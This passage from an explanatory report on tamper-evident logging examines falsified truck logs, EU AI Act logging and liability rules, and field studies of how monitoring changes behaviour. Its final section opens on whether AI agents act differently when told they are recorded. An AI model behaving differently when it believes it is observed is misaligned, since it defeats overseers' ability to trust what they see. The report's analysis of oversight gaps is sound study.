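Other carriers and vendors have falsified logs too, but nobody seems to have measured how many. Inspectors told the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of enforcement agencies, that they find such fraud "every shift, at least once or twice". When FMCSA acted against a large group of devices in November 2026, the Department of Transportation said some vendors had removed driving time at a customer's request, even while the truck was moving. Land Line's *A 'historic' crackdown* lists this and other examples, including some where the altered logs implied truck speeds of up to 130 miles an hour.

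Inspectors often find false entries by comparing the log with documents that the carrier does not control. In one example from Transport Topics, a fuel receipt and a cargo document placed a driver in Fargo, North Dakota, on 1 January, while his log placed him in Santa Fe, New Mexico. The hospital can check its vendor's log against its bank statement in the same way.

*How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* (Lockridge, 2026) cites an alliance analysis which found that fleets with tampering violations had a 56 per cent higher rate of reportable crashes. Tampering may have contributed by letting tired drivers keep driving, but carriers that tamper with logs probably also neglect their brakes.

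According to FreightWaves, the federal specification provides some protection against tampering by requiring sequence numbers and checksums, short values calculated from the data so that a later change will show. But a vendor that alters a log can also renumber the entries and recalculate the checksums, just as a careful engineer can rebuild a hash chain.

If each device sent FMCSA a fingerprint of its log every hour, a vendor could not shorten yesterday's shift without causing a mismatch. This anchoring would probably also have exposed Triton's changes after the crash, but it would not have exposed the invented colleague, because his entries were false from the start.

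The NTSB recommended that FMCSA require devices to keep an audit log of the changes people make. As FreightWaves describes it, the audit log would contain:

- the time of each driver login and the person who made it
- the name of anyone who edited a record
- drivers' licence numbers
- changes to the list of active drivers

At Triton, such a log could have shown that somebody in an office had logged in a driver who was supposed to be in the cab. The log would work best against a dishonest carrier with an honest vendor. A vendor willing to rewrite the hours could also rewrite the audit log, unless somebody else held a copy.

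### Revocations, vetting and trucks off the road

On 1 December 2025, FMCSA announced what it called a "complete overhaul" of its approval process for electronic logging devices. Its staff now review a vendor's contact details, technical specifications and pictures of the device before listing it. They also check each application against the lists of active and revoked devices, because vendors had been re-registering revoked ones. The agency can approve an application, refuse it, ask for more information or examine it further. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Securing Our Roads* (2026) lists the new vetting as one of the department's achievements. However, FMCSA still does not test the devices in trucks, and FreightWaves points out that the new process does not address the NTSB's recommendation on audit logs.

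The agency has also removed devices faster. It revoked 38 in 2025, over 80 per cent more than in 2024, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* (2026). In May 2026 it revoked another 12. CCJ's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* (2026) reports that two of the 12 shared an address and ownership with another device, which drivers at a 200-truck fleet had linked in sworn declarations to an on-demand editing service. In November the agency revoked 121 at once, and manufacturers withdrew 12 more.

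Revocation affects honest carriers too. Land Line's *ELD reinstated after feds pull over 100 devices from approved list* (2026) reports that carriers using the devices revoked in November have until 12 January 2027 to replace them, and their drivers should use paper logs or logging software until then. A measure against false electronic records therefore returns some drivers to paper logs, which electronic records were meant to replace, for up to 60 days. FMCSA restored one of the 121 devices within a week but did not explain what had been wrong with it.

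Since 1 April 2026, the alliance's criteria have required roadside inspectors to place a driver out of service, which bars him from driving for a time, if they find a false log that results from tampering. According to Overdrive's *ELD tampering officially an out-of-service violation* (2026), inspectors treat a false log as tampering only when the record is too corrupted for them to work out roughly when the driver drove and rested. The driver cannot benefit from making his hours impossible to reconstruct, because the inspector no longer has to prove that he exceeded the limit.

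This lets the second principal's inspector halt the activity, but only after he has stopped a truck and read its log. The logging device itself does not prevent anyone from driving a twelfth hour.

The American Trucking Associations (ATA), an industry body, wants independent organisations to certify electronic logging devices (ELDs), as they do in Canada. In November 2026 it published six recommendations, which FleetOwner's *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud* summarises. One is to have software check the records for file numbers out of sequence, impossible distances and altered driver details, and send suspicious records to a human reviewer. These checks might work better than certification when a vendor sells a sound device and then alters logs on request. They would also help with the shortage of people to read the logs, since software can check logs from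 trucks that no inspector has stopped.

FMCSA has been considering changes to the device rules since 2022, when it asked for comments and received more than a thousand. Its agenda listed a formal proposal for November 2026, according to Land Line's *Flurry of rules from FMCSA headed your way?* (2026), but the agency does not appear to have published one by early December. The Department of Transportation has already said it will keep the exemption for pre-2000 engines.

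## What does EU law require AI systems to log, and who sees it?

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires some AI systems to keep logs, but leaves most of the logs' design to the company that makes the system. By contrast, the EU specifies truck recorders in detail, including the cards used to access them.

Under the Act, the first principal can be either the provider or the deployer of an AI system. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has somebody develop it, and markets it under its own name. The deployer is the company that uses the system in its work. The main second principal is the public authority that each member state appoints to supervise AI products on its market.

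### Which systems are high-risk

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act that includes the July 2026 changes, gives the current definition in Article 6. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an independent safety assessment under one of the EU product laws in Annex I. An AI controller that shuts down a gas boiler when it burns badly is a likely example. Cars and aircraft follow their own safety laws, so the Act's logging articles do not apply to AI in them.

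A system is also high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes uses in employment, education, law enforcement, migration, essential services and the courts. There is an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only perform a narrow procedural task, but it never covers systems that profile people. The provider decides whether its own system qualifies for the exception. If it decides that it does, it must document its reasoning, register the system and show the reasoning to any authority that asks.

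The hospital's invoice agent would probably not be high-risk, because paying suppliers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act would then not require a log of the agent's payments, and the hospital would have to rely on its contract for one. If the same vendor sold the hospital a system for ranking job applicants, that system would normally be high-risk.

### The 2026 postponement

None of the logging duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I products, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards and official guidance were late, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), a summary by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group.

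The Omnibus left the wording of the logging articles unchanged but created a way to reduce the duties for Annex I products. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission can limit several of the Act's requirements, including automatic logging, the provider's duty to keep logs and the authorities' access to them. It may do so only where a product's own safety law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the limits, so manufacturers of these products, such as boilers, do not yet know exactly which logging duties they will have.

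### What the system must record

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which somebody has substantially modified it
- the provider's monitoring of the product after sale
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use

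The provider works out which events those are. The Act gives a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that searches a crowd for faces in a police database. The logs for these systems must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who checked the result.

Article 12 concerns what the system can do. No article expressly forbids deployers from switching logging off, but they must follow the provider's instructions for use. A careful provider would therefore state in the instructions that logging must stay on.

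### Who keeps the log, and for how long

Article 19 requires providers to retain the logs they control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Data protection law, for example, may require a shorter period. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

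Six months is short compared with the ten years for which the Act requires the provider to keep its technical documentation after the system goes on the market. An authority investigating an accident in the system's third year could find out how the provider designed the system, but might find no record of what it did a year earlier.

Article 21 requires providers to give an authority access to the logs they control when it makes a reasoned request. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU who can also supply the logs. The authority must keep what it receives confidential. Article 21 covers only providers, but deployers have a general duty to cooperate with the authorities.

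The company therefore keeps the logs, and the authority can see them on request. An officer checking a truck can download the tachograph data with his own control card, whereas an authority overseeing AI has to ask the provider for the data. These articles give no access to customers, insurers or people the system has harmed. People affected by certain decisions can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role, but they cannot ask for the log.

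### Reporting a serious incident

Authorities may also learn of a problem without asking. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which the Act defines as those that lead directly or indirectly to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
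- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread breach. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authority.

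These limits shorten the delay only after somebody has noticed the harm. If a hiring system rejects qualified applicants for eight months before anyone suspects a problem, the 15 days start in the eighth month, when the earliest logs may already be gone.

The provider also reads the log before the authority does, since it needs the log to judge whether its system was the cause. Until the provider has informed the authority, Article 73 prohibits it from altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. But the article does not expressly require the provider to stop deleting old logs. The Commission consulted on guidance for these reports in September 2025 and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, had not published the final version by late July 2026.

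The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73. The article covers only high-risk systems, however, and the rules that define those systems are postponed, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

### The Act and the four conditions

The Act best meets the last of the four conditions for a useful log, that the reader can act on it. Authorities can make a provider correct, withdraw or recall a system. A company that fails in its duties, including keeping logs, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also does not depend on logs alone to prevent harm. A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk must stop using it, and the system's design must let a person interrupt it.

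It is less certain that anyone outside the company will read the log. Deployers must monitor their systems and providers must collect experience from their use, but the authority does not regularly receive a copy of the log. It usually won't know what to request until it receives an incident report or a complaint. Some countries have also been slow to appoint an authority. The deadline was August 2025, but nearly a year later only a limited number of member states, including Ireland and Italy, had told the Commission whom to contact.

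Withholding a log is illegal but not difficult, because the company may hold the only copy. It could delete a week of damaging entries and blame a disk failure. It could also move the logs to another firm and argue that it no longer controls them, though an authority would probably reply that a company controls what its contractor stores for it.

The Act does not meet the first condition, that nobody can change the record unnoticed. None of its articles on logs requires tamper evidence, such as a hash chain or a fingerprint of the log held by an outsider. Article 15 requires cybersecurity, including resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. The provider is not a third party to its own system, so this requirement does not protect an authority against a provider that edits the log. A provider can be fined for giving an authority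 false information, but the authority would need other evidence to detect this.

### What the draft standards add

A technical standard could fill this gap. When the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Two standards on AI logs are in preparation. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical content, while the European one, prEN 18229-1, fits it to the AI Act. Neither was final in June 2026, but ISO's catalogue page, *Artificial intelligence*, now lists the international standard as under publication. The European one is due in May 2027, about six months before the first logging duties begin.

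CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the European standards body's copy of the international draft, requires an organisation to identify its own needs for integrity and confidentiality. The draft lists checking the log for tampering only as something that logging "can include". Standards use "shall" for requirements and "can" for possibilities, so a company could follow this draft without making its log tamper-evident.

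Where relevant, the draft requires the technical documentation to specify how the system handles failures, such as what it does when the log's memory is full. The provider may choose a fail-open or a fail-closed design, but must document which it chose.

The draft's rules on access favour the company that already holds the log, which decides for itself how much integrity the original needs. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from a German engineering association, governance rules determine who may read, write or delete entries. An outsider may have access only if it has permission and can guarantee that it will store the log securely, protect its integrity and delete it when it is no longer needed.

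The European draft, the May 2026 version of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, requires more in some respects. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not happen, such as a boiler controller failing to shut down the burner when it should have. The draft also ties retention to the type of harm. If a foreseeable harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until the harm can be identified and attributed, which could take much longer than six months.

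The same draft describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct how a system functioned, so that an authority or the provider can verify that it worked as intended. It does not name customers or injured people among the readers. The draft has a clause on log protection, but a provider could decline to follow it whatever the final text requires, because the European Union defines a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". A provider that did not follow the standard would have to satisfy only Article 12, which does not mention tampering.

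### Should the Act have required tamper evidence?

The arguments for leaving out tamper evidence concern cost, privacy and technical neutrality. CEN's copy of the international draft acknowledges that logging adds complexity and expense and can slow a system. Those are good reasons not to record everything or make every small company pay an outside custodian, but they are poor reasons to omit tamper evidence, which added very little delay in tests of the Agent Flight Recorder.

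The privacy argument is stronger, because a hiring system's log may contain thousands of applicants' details, and each extra copy or year of storage makes a leak more likely. Applicants may also have a right to have some of their data erased, which is hard to reconcile with a record that nobody may change. A designer can reduce the conflict by storing only cryptographic fingerprints outside the company, each computed from a log entry and a random number. The company can then delete the details when the law requires it, and the remaining fingerprint shows only that an entry existed. A data protection authority might still treat the fingerprint as personal data while the company holds the original entry.

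A technically neutral law specifies a result and leaves the method open. The same few articles apply to a boiler controller, an exam-marking program and a face recognition system at a border, so a rule requiring one kind of hash chain would suit some of them badly. Such a rule would also become outdated. The international draft similarly allows logging in software, hardware or a combination of the two.

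But a law can protect records from unnoticed changes without requiring a particular technique, as the American rule for broker-dealers does. The EU's 2023 machinery regulation similarly requires a machine to collect evidence of interventions in its software, whether legitimate or not. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists a draft standard to support that regulation, covering protection against corruption, a tracing log and the collection of evidence. These rules concern changes to the machine rather than to a log of its decisions, but they show that EU lawmakers can require evidence of tampering in technology-neutral terms.

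The law's restraint therefore seems reasonable for custody but hard to justify for tamper evidence. Having an outsider hold every log would create costs and privacy risks that vary greatly between systems. Requiring that later changes to a log be detectable would have taken one sentence and cost companies little. That requirement would not have been enough on its own against a provider that controls the whole system, but it would have given authorities a reason to ask where the logs' fingerprints were kept.

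### Deleted logs and product liability

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, gives injured people a way to obtain evidence that the AI Act does not. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Each member state has to write the directive into national law, so the details may vary.

A claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Her case is hard to prove when the manufacturer has all the data. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can therefore ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.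 If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective.

Suppose a woman buys a gas boiler in spring 2029. Its AI controller adjusts the mixture of gas and air, and should shut down the burner before carbon monoxide builds up. On the night of 10 January 2030, carbon monoxide from the boiler poisons her and causes lasting nerve damage. The controller sends its log to the manufacturer, which deletes every entry after six months, so it deletes the record of that night on 10 July. She sues in September, having had no earlier contact with the manufacturer.

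She first makes her claim plausible with a hospital blood test that shows carbon monoxide poisoning and a gas engineer's finding that the flue was clear and the boiler correctly installed. The court then orders the manufacturer to disclose the log, and the manufacturer replies that it no longer has one.

It is unclear whether the court should presume a defect, because the Directive is too new for courts to have settled the question. The manufacturer will argue that it has to disclose only evidence at its disposal, and that it deleted this log before it had heard of her. She can answer that six months is only the minimum under the AI Act, and that a device that can poison people needs a longer period. CEN's European draft would support her on this point, because her injury is irreversible. But even if the manufacturer deleted the log too early, a court might hold that breaking a retention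 rule is different from refusing disclosure.

If she loses that argument, the court must still presume a defect if she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use, or if the boiler did not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent this kind of harm. The Directive's introduction applies the second presumption to products that lack the means of logging required by law, but her boiler could keep a log.

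Her best remaining argument may be the rule for complex products. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect is likely. The missing log helps show that proof is difficult, and the engineer's report helps show that a defect is likely. The court can then presume that the defect caused her poisoning if such a defect typically causes that kind of damage.

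The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions, but the lost log might have been its best evidence too. If the controller did shut down the burner that night, the manufacturer no longer has the entry that would prove it.

Her position would change with the history of the log.

| What happened to the log | Effect on her claim |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer has it and refuses to disclose it | The court presumes a defect |
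| The manufacturer deleted it after she complained | Probably the same, although the Directive has no express rule on deletion |
| The manufacturer deleted it after six months, before she complained | Open to argument |
| The boiler could not keep a log, although the law required it | She has a good argument for presuming a defect |
| She bought the boiler in 2027 and it kept no log | The Directive applies but the AI Act's logging duty generally does not, so she needs other evidence |

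The AI Act may let the manufacturer delete the log after six months, but the Directive generally gives an injured person three years to sue, starting when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The log could therefore be gone before she sues. She has good reason to write to the manufacturer immediately and ask it to preserve the log, because deletion after that letter would be much harder to defend.

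The Directive may also discourage some companies from keeping logs that the law does not require. If a manufacturer outside the high-risk rules keeps logs, it may have to give a claimant the proof of a defect, and it can avoid this by keeping none. The rule for complex products weakens this incentive, because a court may presume a defect when one is too difficult to prove, and a manufacturer without logs would struggle to rebut the presumption.

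The hospital could not use the Directive to recover a double payment to Birch Linen. The Directive compensates only natural persons, and only for injury, damaged property, and lost or corrupted data. The hospital would have to rely on its contract with the vendor instead.

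## When does being recorded change what people do?

Recording deters people only if they expect it to have bad consequences for them. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in 1968. In its simplest form, a person breaks a rule when the gain exceeds the expected sanction, which is the size of the sanction multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Someone who can gain $100 will risk a $1,000 fine if the chance of paying it is one in twenty, because the expected fine is only $50.

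When the evidence is a log, that chance has three parts:

expected sanction = chance recorded × chance read × chance acted on × sanction

Altering or withholding an entry lowers the first chance, because the reader never sees a true record of the act.

Suppose the vendor's staff must check unusual invoices by hand before the agent pays them. Skipping a check saves the vendor $100 in labour, but under the contract the vendor owes the hospital $1,000 for each one skipped. The log captures 95 per cent of skipped checks. The hospital reads 5 per cent of the entries, and when it finds a skipped check, it collects the charge half the time. The expected sanction is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.5 × $1,000, or $23.75, so the vendor profits from skipping. The table shows what happens if the hospital improves one factor at a time.

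| Change | Expected sanction | More than the $100 gain? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $23.75 | No |
| The log captures every skipped check | $25.00 | No |
| The hospital always collects the charge | $47.50 | No |
| The hospital reads half the entries | $237.50 | Yes |

A better recorder would hardly help here, because the recorder was already good. The hospital has the most room to improve in how many entries it reads, and the vendor stops profiting once it reads about 21 per cent of them. The hospital could instead keep reading 5 per cent and raise the charge above $4,210, but the vendor would fight a charge that large much harder. Software that picks out suspicious entries would probably work better, because deterrence depends on the chance that somebody reads the bad ones.

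This calculation treats each skipped check separately, which understates the deterrent effect of a lasting record. If the vendor skips 20 checks, the hospital has about a 38 per cent chance of successfully charging for at least one. If one successful charge would prompt the hospital to go back through the log and charge for all the others it finds, the vendor can expect to lose more than $7,000 for a gain of $2,000. A habitual offender therefore has much more to fear from a log than someone who breaks a rule once, provided that the reader is willing to go back through earlier entries.

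People also act on what they believe the chances are, and those beliefs may be far from the truth when recording begins. Several field studies show what happened as people learned the true chances. None of the researchers set out to test the three parts separately, and usually more than one thing changed at once.

### Software that reads the till

A restaurant's sales records can contain signs of staff theft that managers may have no time to look for. In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied 392 restaurants owned by five firms that adopted theft-monitoring software. The restaurants started using it on different dates, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those still waiting. Theft fell after adoption. Revenue rose by about 7 per cent, according to a Washington University in St. Louis press release on the study, *IT monitoring effective in deterring restaurant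 fraud*. The improvement came mainly from workers changing their behaviour, and much less from dishonest workers leaving.

The software mines sales data, so it mainly raised the chance that somebody would notice a theft. The manager then decided what to do. *Restaurant Theft* (Gust, 2021) quotes the researchers' interviews with managers, whose responses varied, though most said they stepped in when theft was "repeated or substantial". A waiter who stole a little, once, might therefore have gone unpunished even after the software flagged him. Theft fell anyway, perhaps because waiters could not be sure what their manager would tolerate.

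The firms chose to buy the software, however, and a firm worried about theft may also tighten its management in other ways. The researchers also used the software to measure theft, so a waiter who switched to a method it could not detect would have looked honest. The rise in revenue offers some reassurance, because hiding theft better would not increase sales. One explanation they examined is that workers shifted their effort from stealing to selling, which earns them tips. That would also be displacement, but a more welcome kind than truck drivers speeding to make up for lost hours.

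### Teachers with cameras

Seva Mandir, a charity that runs one-teacher village schools in Rajasthan, India, made its response to the record of teachers' attendance automatic. Its schools close when the teacher is absent, and unannounced visits in August 2003 found 44 per cent of teachers absent. The charity had tried scolding them and threatening dismissal. In September it gave cameras to 57 randomly chosen schools, in an experiment evaluated in *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011).

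A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. The camera stamped the date and time on each photograph, and heavy tape and a seal protected the buttons that set them. A day counted if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children.

The charity then calculated each teacher's pay from the photographs. A teacher earned 500 rupees for a month with ten or fewer valid days, plus 50 rupees (about $1.15) for each additional day. A teacher with 20 valid days therefore earned 1,000 rupees, the flat monthly wage at 56 comparison schools without cameras. Over 30 months, teachers were absent 21 per cent of the time in the camera schools and 42 per cent in the comparison schools. After a year, children in the camera schools scored modestly higher on tests, by 0.17 standard deviations.

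In terms of the model, all three chances were close to one. Duflo and colleagues compared the photographs with their unannounced visits on 1,337 school days and found that a teacher had left between two valid photographs on only 4 per cent of those days. Seva Mandir checked the film and adjusted the pay every time, so the sanction for missing a day was small but nearly certain. Teachers in the comparison schools could be dismissed, a much larger sanction, but the charity dismissed nobody during the study, even though some teachers were absent for almost a month.

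The pay, rather than the recording, could explain the change in behaviour. Teachers received the cameras and the bonus together, and the researchers say it was not feasible to give some teachers a camera without a bonus. They looked instead at the end of the month. A teacher who had worked only five days, with five left, could reach ten at most, so he would earn 500 rupees whether he came or not. The camera would still record his absence. The count restarted on the first of the next month, and each day he worked could again help him earn a bonus.

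Teachers who had fallen too far behind to earn the month's bonus were more likely to turn up on the first day of the new month than on the last day of the old one. Teachers already earning the bonus showed no such increase. The photographic monitoring was the same on both days and only the money differed, so the money affected attendance.

The researchers then built a mathematical model of the teachers' decisions from the camera schools' data. When they set the bonus to zero, the model closely predicted attendance in the comparison schools, which had neither a bonus nor cameras. This suggests that recording alone had little effect on attendance. The test would fail if teachers feared the charity would punish them for a low monthly total, since that fear would also reset on the first of the month. But the charity judged teachers on a year or more of attendance, and the comparison schools showed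 no monthly pattern.

Recording was still necessary, because the charity could not have paid teachers by the day without reliable proof of who had come. The cameras apparently raised attendance mostly by making this new kind of contract possible, rather than by making teachers feel watched. The effect lasted, although the gap narrowed. Between September 2006 and September 2007, teachers' attendance was 72 per cent in the camera schools and 61 per cent in the others. Teachers in the camera schools did not make up for coming more often by working less, since on unannounced visits to open schools they were as likely to be teaching as the others.

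### Nurses whose absences became exemptions

Seva Mandir next tried a similar scheme with government nurses in the same district. This time the charity kept the record but could not change the nurses' pay. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes how the scheme failed.

Seva Mandir installed locked, password-protected time-stamping machines in rural health centres. On monitored days, a nurse had to sign and stamp a register fixed to the wall at nine, around midday and at three. Each month, Seva Mandir collected the registers, counted the absences and reported them to the local health administration, which paid the nurses. In February 2006, the district's chief medical officer announced that a nurse absent for more than half the monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence, and would be suspended after a second such month.

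At first the scheme worked well. Between May and October 2006, unannounced visits to single-nurse centres found the nurse present on 59 per cent of monitored days, compared with 30 per cent at similar centres without the machines. From November to the following June, the figure was 43 per cent for both groups. By July 2007 the monitored nurses were present less often than the others. The size of the early effect is uncertain because visits to the comparison centres did not begin until September 2006, but the later collapse is clear. At centres with a second nurse on a temporary contract, the effect lasted longer but also disappeared.

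The nurses could miss work without forging any stamps. As they stopped coming, the official record showed hardly any more absences, but it showed more "exempt days", on which a nurse was supposedly doing other official work, and more days with a broken machine. Only a nurse's superiors at a larger health centre could tell whether an exemption was genuine, and they accepted the exemptions. Banerjee and colleagues considered whether nurses really had been given more work elsewhere. They could not get the officials' own list of exemptions, but they confirmed that official meetings had not become more frequent. The increase was in exemptions for surveys and immunisation work in the villages, which nobody could check.

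Broken machines let nurses exploit a gap in the rules. A nurse whose machine had failed did not have to stamp until the charity replaced it, and the charity could not replace it if she was never at the centre. Some machines looked as if somebody had thrown them at a wall. From September 2007, nurses had to take a broken machine to a nearby office and collect it within three days.

Seva Mandir read the record and reported its findings, including graphs of the rising exemptions. The third part of the chain failed because the power to act belonged to an administration under pressure from the nurses. Officials would have been embarrassed to openly cancel a scheme that asked nurses to come only half the time, so they left it in force and excused the absences. The villagers did not push back either. Few used the centres even when a nurse was there, and the number of patients did not rise. The hospital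 would be in Seva Mandir's position if its contract let the vendor's managers decide which missing entries to excuse.

Later attempts had similar problems. According to the presentation slides for Dhaliwal and Hanna's *Deal with the Devil* (2014), a study of a bureaucratic reform in India, monitoring health workers could improve health. But the monitoring happened only with outside help, nobody enforced the contracts, and other forms of corruption increased, even though the reform had been the government's idea. Callen and colleagues (2013) call the teachers' cameras a notable exception among attempts to reduce public workers' absence through more inspections. They add that such attempts do especially badly when inspectors have no technology that limits their discretion.

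### Police officers who choose when to record

A police officer whose actions are recorded by a body-worn camera can also prevent the recording by leaving the camera off. *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) analysed ten trials involving 2,122 officers in eight police departments. The researchers randomly assigned 4,915 shifts to be worked with or without cameras. On camera shifts, officers were meant to record every encounter and tell people they were being recorded.

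On average, the cameras had no effect on how often officers used force. But officers in many places did not follow the rules, and the results differed according to who decided when to record.

| What officers did | Trials | Use of force on camera shifts, compared with other shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the rules on all shifts | 3 | 37% lower |
| Chose when to record on camera shifts, and followed the rules on other shifts | 3 | 71% higher |
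| Chose when to record on all shifts | 4 | No detectable difference |

The first row fits the deterrence model. An officer who cannot switch the camera off has to assume that somebody will watch the footage if there is a complaint, while one who can switch it off has much less to fear. That would explain why force did not fall in the other trials, but not why it rose by 71 per cent in three of them. Ariel and colleagues suggest that officers switched on the camera when an encounter was already turning violent, or that switching it on made people angrier.

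If the comparison covers every encounter on a shift, as the design implies, choosing to record only the violent ones could not by itself raise the measured rate of force. Provoking people could raise it, and so could a drop in arrests, because the researchers measured force per arrest. They cite a trial in Mesa, Arizona, in which officers with cameras were less likely to make an arrest. If something similar happened here, the rate would have risen without any more force.

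The comparison between the groups is also weaker evidence than the individual trials. The researchers assigned shifts at random, but they did not randomize how much freedom officers had to choose, and a department whose officers follow a research protocol may be better run in other ways. Two of the three trials in the first row had only 22 and 23 officers.

A much larger trial in Washington, DC, found no effect even though officers mostly recorded. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, by Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, reports on 2,224 officers, including 1,189 the police department assigned to wear cameras. Department policy required them to start recording as soon as they received a call. Officers in the camera group uploaded about 665 videos each per year, compared with about 14 for the other officers.

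The estimated effect of cameras was 74 more uses of force and 57 more complaints per 1,000 officers a year, with standard errors of 87 and 41, so neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The results were similar in all seven of the city's police districts. This counts against the idea that taking away officers' discretion is enough to reduce force. The spoken warning in the ten earlier trials might explain some of the difference, if it affected citizens more than officers.

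Yokum and colleagues offer several explanations for the lack of effect. Officers may have stopped noticing the cameras. About a third of calls involved officers from both groups, so those without a camera often worked beside someone wearing one. Bystanders' phones and street cameras may also have been recording everyone already. The researchers found little support for the last two explanations, because use of force and complaints didn't change in either group when the cameras arrived, and the cameras had no effect even at night, when fewer other people would be filming.

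Unwatched footage is another plausible explanation, though not one they offer. At 665 videos of about 11 minutes each, an officer recorded roughly 122 hours a year. The whole camera group recorded about 145,000 hours, which would take some 80 people working full time to watch. If supervisors look at a video only after a complaint, an officer who expects no complaint has little reason to behave differently, however reliably the camera records.

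Other cities have had different results. Policing Project's *Do Body-Worn Cameras Actually Reduce Police Use of Force?* describes a Las Vegas study in which officers with cameras used less force and received fewer complaints. They also made more arrests and issued more citations, which some supporters of the cameras had not wanted.

The Washington trial and the ten earlier ones measured force mainly from officers' own reports, which could hide a real improvement. If an officer with a camera reports a shove he would once have left out, recorded force may stay level while actual force falls. Yokum and colleagues acknowledge that unreported force could have fallen undetected, but they think a large hidden effect is implausible.

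### Air readings that bypass local officials

China had a similar problem with air pollution data, because the officials it judged by the figures also supplied them. Local environmental bureaus collected readings from monitoring stations and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them. A bureau could leave out the worst hours or report a lower number. The central government, the second principal here, was acting on a record that the recorded party could edit.

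Between 2012 and 2014, China's central government automated the country's air-pollution monitoring stations, which now send their readings to Beijing and the public in real time. Software raises an alert when readings from nearby stations disagree. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) compares the readings of 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after each city switched.

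The researchers looked at PM10, airborne particles no more than 10 micrometres across. After automation, the reported level jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, about 35 per cent of the average afterwards, and stayed high. The instruments that measured PM10 were the same before and after, and satellite measurements of particles in the air showed no jump, so the earlier figures had left out roughly a third of the pollution. Of 74 cities that the researchers could examine individually, 33 showed statistically significant underreporting, which tended to be worse in poorer and more polluted places.

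A city could have made its earlier figures look more honest by switching to the new system in a season when the air was improving anyway. Greenstone and colleagues therefore also ran a separate analysis of the cities that switched on the central government's deadline. Live reporting may not account for all of the improvement in reporting, because the new system also required at least 20 hours of readings for a daily PM10 average, up from 12, which left less room to drop the most polluted hours.

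Automation stopped most of the false reporting, but the study does not show that it deterred pollution. Satellite data suggest that the air improved between 2011 and 2016, but China was also pursuing a broad campaign against pollution then, so the whole trend cannot be attributed to the monitors. People learned from the accurate figures at once. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply after a city switched to automated monitoring and stayed higher, although the government was also publicising the dangers of pollution at the time.

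Some officials then began interfering with the sensors. Sixth Tone's *Xian Air Quality Station Accused of Tampering With Sensors* reports allegations that officials in one district of Xi'an had covered them with cotton. A hash chain would only have preserved readings that were already too low. The suspicious data still led a national oversight body to investigate, and the authorities detained officials for questioning.

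After a string of such scandals, China made it a crime to alter readings or interfere with the monitoring equipment, as Caixin's *Nation Criminalizes Tampering with Air Pollution Data* (2016) reports. That same year, the central government transferred air data collection from the cities to outside operators. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, examines whether local governments have found ways to influence those operators too.

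## Do AI agents behave differently when told they are recorded?

The teachers in Rajasthan learned from their monthly pay what an absence cost them. An AI agent isn't paid and usually starts a task with no memory of earlier ones, so it can learn that it is being recorded only from its training or its instructions. Researchers have therefore compared an agent's behaviour with and without a sentence about recording in its instructions. They keep a record in both cases, so these experiments measure the effect of telling the agent about recording.

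### Tests that no honest program can pass

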